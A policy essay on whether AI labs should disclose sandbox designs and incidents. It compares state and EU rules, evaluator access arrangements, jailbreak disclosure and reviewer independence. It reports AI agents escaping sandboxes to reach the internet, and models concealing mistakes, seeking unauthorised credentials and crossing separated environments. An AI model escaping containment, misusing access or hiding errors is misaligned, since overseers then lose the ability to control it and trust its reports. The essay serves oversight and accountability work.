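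The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same ten topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White, notes that the act also gives a new state office the power to make rules. New York is therefore the state most likely to ask for more about sandboxes later, if the office reads "in detail" strictly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the ten topics and adds a yearly independent audit.

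Only the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) mentions sandboxes by name. Companies can sign the code, which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security applies to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter lists "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation" among its measures against insider threats, including from models that copy themselves out. Companies may use other measures if these achieve the same objective.

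| Rule | Start | What the public receives | What the lab may remove | Deadline for reporting an incident to officials | Sandbox designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework, summaries of risk assessments | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm the lab's cybersecurity, public safety or national security | 15 days | No mention |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same | 72 hours | No mention |
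| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same as in California, plus a redacted audit report | The same | 72 hours | No mention |
| EU code of practice | Enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Description for officials only |

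Under the European code, a lab sends a fuller "Model Report" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies. The report must describe every security measure the lab has taken, and the lab may redact it only where national security law requires. So officials may receive a sandbox description that the public never sees, though the code doesn't specify how detailed it must be. The report is due only when the lab puts a model on the market, by which time a sandbox may have held the model for months. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face breach were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released.

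Under all three state laws, a lab that redacts a document must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. These conditions don't require the lab to include a sandbox design in the document.

### Incident reports that the public does not see

The states define a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but only if the risk could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model counts if somebody is hurt or killed. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit neither category. It might qualify under another, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lab's lawyers could reasonably argue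 either way.

The European definition is wider and covers a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks, if the lab has good reason to suspect its model was involved. But as of August 25, 2026, no European authority had publicly confirmed receiving a report of any of that summer's sandbox incidents, according to The Next Web, which reported that the enforcement unit had roughly 36 staff. The Commission could enforce the rules for these models only from August 2, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

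Even when a lab must report an incident, the report goes only to officials. All three states exempt these reports from their freedom of information laws, and officials publish only anonymised totals once a year. The summaries that labs send, usually every three months, about the risks of using their models internally are also kept from the public. California's bill originally included those assessments in the public disclosures, but late amendments removed them and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

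This is much like the arrangement Brandeis warned against, though slightly stronger because a state attorney general can take a lab to court. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company these laws fully cover. New York can fine labs up to $3 million for later violations, and so can Illinois, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

### One sentence in twenty pages

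On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The 20-page document describes sandboxes in one sentence: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." The sentence appears in a table row about insider threats. The European code also covers sandboxes under insider threats, so it probably prompted the sentence.

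By May 26, some of OpenAI's agents had found a way from their sandbox to the internet. The sentence was still true in a sense, because OpenAI did restrict egress by default and the agents had got around this. Its writer may well have known nothing about the agents. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, but excuses those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A sentence this general would be hard to prove false whatever happened inside the sandbox.

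OpenAI's posts after the breach contain far more detail, though no law required them. The public breach seems to have led the company to disclose more than its legal duties did. This partly supports the view that pressure works, but the pressure came from the incident and Hugging Face's announcement, and had little to do with a legal duty to publish a framework.

### The deadlines OpenAI set for itself

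On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a procedure for future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, or passed information between training environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the disclosure.

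OpenAI now sorts cases into three tracks. It promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally involve complex cases with third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal duties or an agreement to let someone fix a flaw first can delay the details.

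Unlike the state laws, these deadlines apply to reports that go to the public, but they are tightest for the simplest cases. A repeat of the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly go on the slow track because it would involve a victim outside the company. OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs on and can change the policy at any time. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

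The first test came four days later, when OpenAI promptly made the incident of September 20 public. That was a good start, but journalists and legislators were watching the company closely at the time. Cases that arise under less scrutiny will show more about whether the policy lasts.

### Will labs publish only what flatters them?

AI companies have not always kept voluntary promises to publish. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests. Both companies had promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded an AI policy think tank, complained to Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

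Labs sometimes publish things that make them look bad. Anthropic's account of its product sandboxes included some poor results, and OpenAI described six unflattering incidents. But readers can't tell how many other incidents a lab considered and left out, so a lab that admits six small failures may look more honest than it is.

Specifying what labs must publish deals with part of this problem. If every lab had to state how many times a model had got past a sandbox boundary, a lab that left the line blank would stand out, and readers would suspect that the number was high. Labs with good records would then want to publish, and the rest would lose trust by staying silent. This works only if readers know that the lab has the figure. Labs would also need a common definition of an escape, because otherwise a lab could report none by calling each one a misconfiguration. Irregular, the testing contractor,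 insisted that its failure was no "sandbox escape", which was correct under a narrow definition.

Independent inspectors could also check the figures, as they do for restaurants. Brandeis described how such independence can fail. The 57 participants who shared the profits from one share issue included a local bank president, whom the group gave $10,000 of stock. Customers might have asked his opinion, and the stock was "to teach him not to shrug his shoulders". Brandeis wanted advertisements to name everyone who shared in the profits so that investors could tell whether their adviser was disinterested. Illinois goes further by forbidding AI auditors and the labs they audit from having a financial interest in each other, though the lab still pays for the audit.

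### When "security" covers something else

A lab may want to keep its sandbox secret for reasons unrelated to intruders. The design might be valuable, since a sandbox used for training reveals something about how the lab trains its models, and competitors could copy it. That is a reasonable motive, and the state laws explicitly let labs redact trade secrets. The design might also be embarrassingly weak. No law allows redaction for that reason, so a lab with a weak design has a strong incentive to cite security instead.

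Outsiders can roughly test that claim by asking what an attacker could do with the missing detail. The table does this informally for some details like those in OpenAI's report on the breach.

| Detail | Useful to an intruder? | Embarrassing to the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Address and software version of a package server | Yes | No |
| Flaw in that server, not yet repaired | Yes | Somewhat |
| How long the lab took to stop a model | Hardly | Yes |
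| Staff saw a warning and let the test continue | Hardly | Yes |
| Number of earlier incidents of the same kind | Hardly | Yes |

Details that embarrass a lab without helping an intruder are mostly about how people behaved, and Brandeis's kind of pressure depends on publishing them. If a lab withholds them on grounds of security, readers should be suspicious. But the test isn't perfect, because some embarrassing details also help intruders. If a lab publishes a slow shutdown time, an intruder learns how long an attack might run before anyone intervenes. A lab that is about to replace a slow procedure could fairly ask to do so before publishing.

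The rule that a lab must explain its redactions helps a little. Readers would easily believe a lab that said it had removed two paragraphs on network addresses, but they would question one that removed its whole account of an incident for "security reasons". The lab also has to keep the original for five years, so a court or an investigator might compare it with the published version. These safeguards only work if the lab wrote down the details in the first place. OpenAI's framework had only one sentence about its sandbox, so OpenAI had no need to redact anything about it.

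One reader who commented on Transformer's article was tired of hearing that "we need transparency" and asked how governments could require disclosure without leaking sensitive information to other labs or hostile states. Disclosing conduct separately from configuration partly answers the question, because a lab can report how quickly it reacted without revealing what it was defending.

### Could exposure make staff keep quiet?

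An engineer may decide not to write up a near miss if the note might end up in the newspapers, and managers may prefer not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents only because it chose to search its old test runs, and a company more worried about headlines could have chosen not to. Neither California's nor New York's reporting rule requires a lab to search. California's 15-day deadline begins when a lab discovers an incident, so it never begins for a lab that never searches. New York's 72 hours can begin once the lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay by declining to reach a conclusion.

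Public counts could make this worse. A lab with excellent monitoring would detect more escapes than a careless one, so it would look more dangerous in a table of totals. For a fair comparison, labs would also have to publish how they search, such as what share of test runs they review. Readers could then see that three incidents found among all of a lab's runs may be a better record than none found in a small sample.

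Confidential reporting is the usual remedy, because staff and managers have less to fear from a report that only a few officials will read. This is the best defence of the states' decision to keep incident reports out of public view. However, confidentiality also removes the public pressure that was supposed to make the lab careful. The anonymised yearly totals will warn other labs about common kinds of failure, but nobody will be able to use them to hold a particular company to account.

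A lab can also protect people who speak up. Under OpenAI's September procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case and, if overruled, take it to senior leadership. The European code's examples of a healthy attitude to risk include the absence of retaliation and anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but late amendments to SB 53 excluded contractors. Staff at a contractor such as Irregular would have been among the people best placed to notice an open internet connection.

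## Can outsiders check a sandbox without its design being made public?

Outsiders can check a sandbox privately if the lab gives some of them access. Reviewers with enough access can compare the design with the actual settings and try to break the running system, which a published design alone doesn't allow. But the lab usually picks the reviewers and has a say in what they may disclose. Most of the evidence on this kind of access comes from reviews of models and products, so it applies to evaluation sandboxes only by analogy.

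### How much should an evaluator see?

Third-party evaluators often get little access and little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European code of practice asks labs to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, so the paper proposes three access levels (AL) for models. The last column of the table extends these levels to sandboxes.

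| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | A similar level for a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update | Run an agent inside and see what it can reach |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each next word | Substantial | A large jump in ability | Also read the design and past incident reports |
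| AL3 | See all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A release that depends on the result | Also read the code and configuration, and switch layers off one at a time |

Different levels would have exposed different failures from 2026. A tester at the lowest level could have found Irregular's open connection, and one at the middle level might have questioned OpenAI's shared package server. A tester at the highest level, who can look up software versions, would have had the best chance of spotting the unpatched Linux flaw.

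Giving outsiders more access also increases what can leak. Charnock and colleagues list knowledge of a company's security architecture among the risks, and warn that an evaluator who works for several labs could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. They think labs can manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and on-site reading rooms.

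METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models, and in May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to get at internal data. METR believes that they saw nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses (METR, 2026). Storing several labs' sandbox designs would make an evaluator a more attractive target, which is a good reason to read such documents at the lab and leave them there.

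### What two government institutes found at OpenAI

In July 2025, CAISI, the US institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two new vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take over that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, and learned otherwise only after further analysis. Someone who could only read about the product would probably have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

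AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some of their restraints removed, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and AISI would try again.

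This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some covered configuration flaws that could let harmful material pass in or out without triggering the moderation system. Publishing the design would not have exposed these flaws.

AISI had help that no ordinary attacker has, and OpenAI notes that malicious users would have had much more trouble reaching some of the same failures. Deep access therefore helps testers find flaws, but their results are a poor guide to how soon a criminal would find them. By the end, AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger. However, OpenAI wrote the public account, and it wanted to recommend the collaboration. Governments fund both institutes, so neither needs a lab's money, but both got access through voluntary agreements.

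### Evidence that METR saw and the public did not

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the clearest example of outsiders seeing evidence that the public could not, though it concerned the speed of research, not sandboxes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed them internal data on matters such as training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models.

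In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The report discloses that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

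METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to say whether a finding depended on redacted material. Readers still can't check the conclusion properly. The main public measurement, based on benchmark scores, gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

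The access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

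A reviewer could do the same for a sandbox. If a lab told the public that its tests "have no internet access" while an internal document listed three exceptions, a reviewer who had read both could report that the public statement was misleading without revealing the exceptions.

METR's contract with Anthropic determines what it may disclose. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR access similar to an employee's, and explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or model architecture. METR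 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These categories are much narrower than the "any non-public information" that Anthropic could remove from the November assessment. That work began two months before the announcement, so earlier terms may have applied. Either way, readers need to see a review's redaction terms to judge how independent it was. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a reposted summary, describes a different arrangement for an earlier METR project. METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used.

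### When both sides have secrets

Evaluators need to hide things too. If a lab sees the test tasks in advance, it can train a model on them or strengthen only the parts of a sandbox that they probe. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current methods protect the lab's secrets far better than the evaluator's. They define the problem with sets. Let Pₘ be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and Rₑ what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. Let Pₑ and Rₘ be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

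Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

The lab and the outside evaluator each need at least one thing that the other wants to hide. In a hypothetical case, the evaluator may need the sandbox's firewall rules, which the lab wants to hide because they reveal how its network is laid out. The lab may want to see the evaluator's escape tests before they run on its machines, while the evaluator wants to keep them secret so it can reuse them at the next lab.

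Monitoring makes it harder to keep an evaluator's tests private from the lab when the test is of a sandbox rather than a model. A lab is supposed to record everything that happens inside a sandbox, so a well-monitored one will also record the evaluator's tests. Bucknall and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set from the model, which ran through OpenAI's interface.

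The evaluator also needs to know that the lab has shown it the real system. A lab could swap in a more cautious version of a model for the test, or improve a sandbox just before an inspection. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. For a sandbox, a lab could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its configuration file, as Anthropic already does for details of unfixed flaws. An evaluator who later received the file could confirm that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the sandbox was running with those settings.

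Labs can already use encrypted file transfer, access logs, and restricted interfaces that let an evaluator analyse a model without copying its weights. Two more ambitious tools, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, are not ready for routine use. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which two parties could combine their secrets without either seeing the other's. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it, so a lab might one day prove that its firewall file contains no rule allowing internet access while keeping the file secret. Charnock and colleagues think both tools need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, still require all the parties to be online at once.

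### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside a lab. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for good reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens when researchers report jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many labs, and Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks independently.

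OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the lab's judgement, based on unpublished criteria, of how serious the flaw is. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even fixed flaws without the company's consent. It is also unclear whether a researcher may tell other companies about a jailbreak that works on their models too. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes or have no such programme. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

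Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks shows that a lab can do without non-disclosure agreements. Anyone can submit a report, publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, though the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the US government reportedly suspended access to a Claude model over its hacking abilities. That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the timing.

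Ordinary security programmes are more likely to accept reports of sandbox flaws than reports of jailbreaks, which are a separate problem. Reports can still be misclassified, as when Anthropic initially treated a data leak in a product as a model safety issue. Non-disclosure agreements matter more for an internal sandbox than for a product, because outsiders can test the sandbox only by invitation and the lab can require silence as a condition of access.

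Coordinated disclosure limits this power with a deadline. Since 1988 CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, helped the affected vendors fix them and published advisories afterwards, so no single vendor can keep a finding secret forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI. It would judge each report's severity by a common standard, warn every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the finder publish after a limited period. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends AI reports into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if labs respond.

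In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms once a lab has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed, and would let them tell governments and other affected labs sooner. An invited sandbox tester could sign a similar agreement. After 90 days, for instance, the tester might publish that one of the sandbox's layers had failed and that the lab took six weeks to repair it, without identifying the software or the method.

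### Private warnings and old designs

Labs can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement among them to share information about jailbreaks and safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use it heavily and to report publicly how much they use it. A similar channel for sandbox incidents could have carried a warning to Irregular's other customers once somebody noticed the problem. But a lab may hesitate to describe a weakness to its competitors.

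Another compromise is to publish a design after replacing it. The delay makes the design much less useful to an intruder, and readers can still compare the lab's earlier claims with what it had built. The nearest example concerns monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) summarises a private report on flaws that the two outsiders found with access to OpenAI's code. The summary came out ten weeks after their work ended and describes the system only as it stood in July.

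Agents quickly got past OpenAI's rebuilt package server, so a lab would have to make sure that the replacement didn't share the old weakness. Publication would also come too late to help anyone the old sandbox failed to protect, and a lab could postpone it indefinitely by changing one part at a time and never declaring the design obsolete.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Flaws it can catch | What may leak | Who decides what to withhold |
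|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review by third-party evaluators | A few specialists see the design, and sometimes code, settings and logs | Weak designs, wrong settings, misleading public claims | The design and the lab's know-how, through the evaluator's staff or computers | The lab, within the agreed terms |
| Testing by government institutes | Official testers see prototypes and internal documents | Flaws that take long, repeated testing to find | The same, through a public body | The lab and the institute, by agreement |
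| Invited bug bounty | Accepted researchers see a product or a copy of the sandbox | Flaws that show up in use | A flaw, if a participant breaks the agreement | The lab |
| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | The finder and owner see the flaw first, then the public does | Flaws in products and shared components | A flaw that the owner hasn't repaired in time | The finder or coordinator, after the deadline |
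| Incident sharing among labs | Other labs see what went wrong | Mistakes that another lab has already noticed | Weaknesses and methods, to competitors | The lab that had the incident |
| Publication after replacement | Everyone sees the old design | False claims about the old sandbox, and weaknesses the new one has inherited | Anything the new design still uses | The lab |

### Too few reviewers, or too close to the lab?

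EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have inside access to Anthropic. METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If METR's staff tend to overlook a certain kind of weakness, several labs could have that weakness and all receive good reviews. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has more reason than most to examine a lab's containment closely.

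METR relies on donations rather than the labs for its income. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But it uses the labs' models for free and needs their permission for access, which could make an evaluator reluctant to offend them. METR acknowledged some influence of this kind on its drafting when it and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents.

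There is also evidence of METR's independence. METR (2026) publicly judged in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report drew on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Three months later, METR's staff began their high-access work at the company. But METR's review did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to withhold the evidence behind the report. Outside reviewers of a sandbox need to check the lab's justification for secrecy as much as the sandbox's engineering.

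In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, doubts that the public should rely on such judgements at all. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Companies rarely make claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. This objection is weaker for sandboxes, where many claims are simple. Whether a test machine can reach an outside address is a yes-or-no question, so accepting a private reviewer's answer requires less trust than accepting an estimate of how fast research is speeding up.

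Public review would involve more people, but they couldn't examine the running system. Suppose each of three evaluators with full access has a 30% chance of noticing a certain design flaw, and each of 100 public readers has a 1% chance. If they all work independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one evaluator finds it (1 − 0.7³) and a 63% chance that at least one reader does (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the flaw is instead a wrong setting that the design doesn't show, the readers' chance falls to zero, however many there are. The evaluators' chance of finding a flaw falls if they all look in the same places, so three from different organisations are better than three colleagues.

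Public authorities could make reviewers less dependent on a lab's goodwill. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check labs' safety frameworks. These checks would be a broader version of the audits that Illinois will require. Licensing would set a minimum standard, but verifiers would still depend on labs if labs could choose and pay them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts Anthropic's redactions as a condition of getting METR's assessment published, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

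Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would make it easier to involve more reviewers and keep them independent. A lab or institute could publish the program that checks whether a sandbox blocks outside connections, and several evaluators could run it separately on the real system. Anyone could then criticise the test, and if the evaluators' results differed, the lab would have to explain why.
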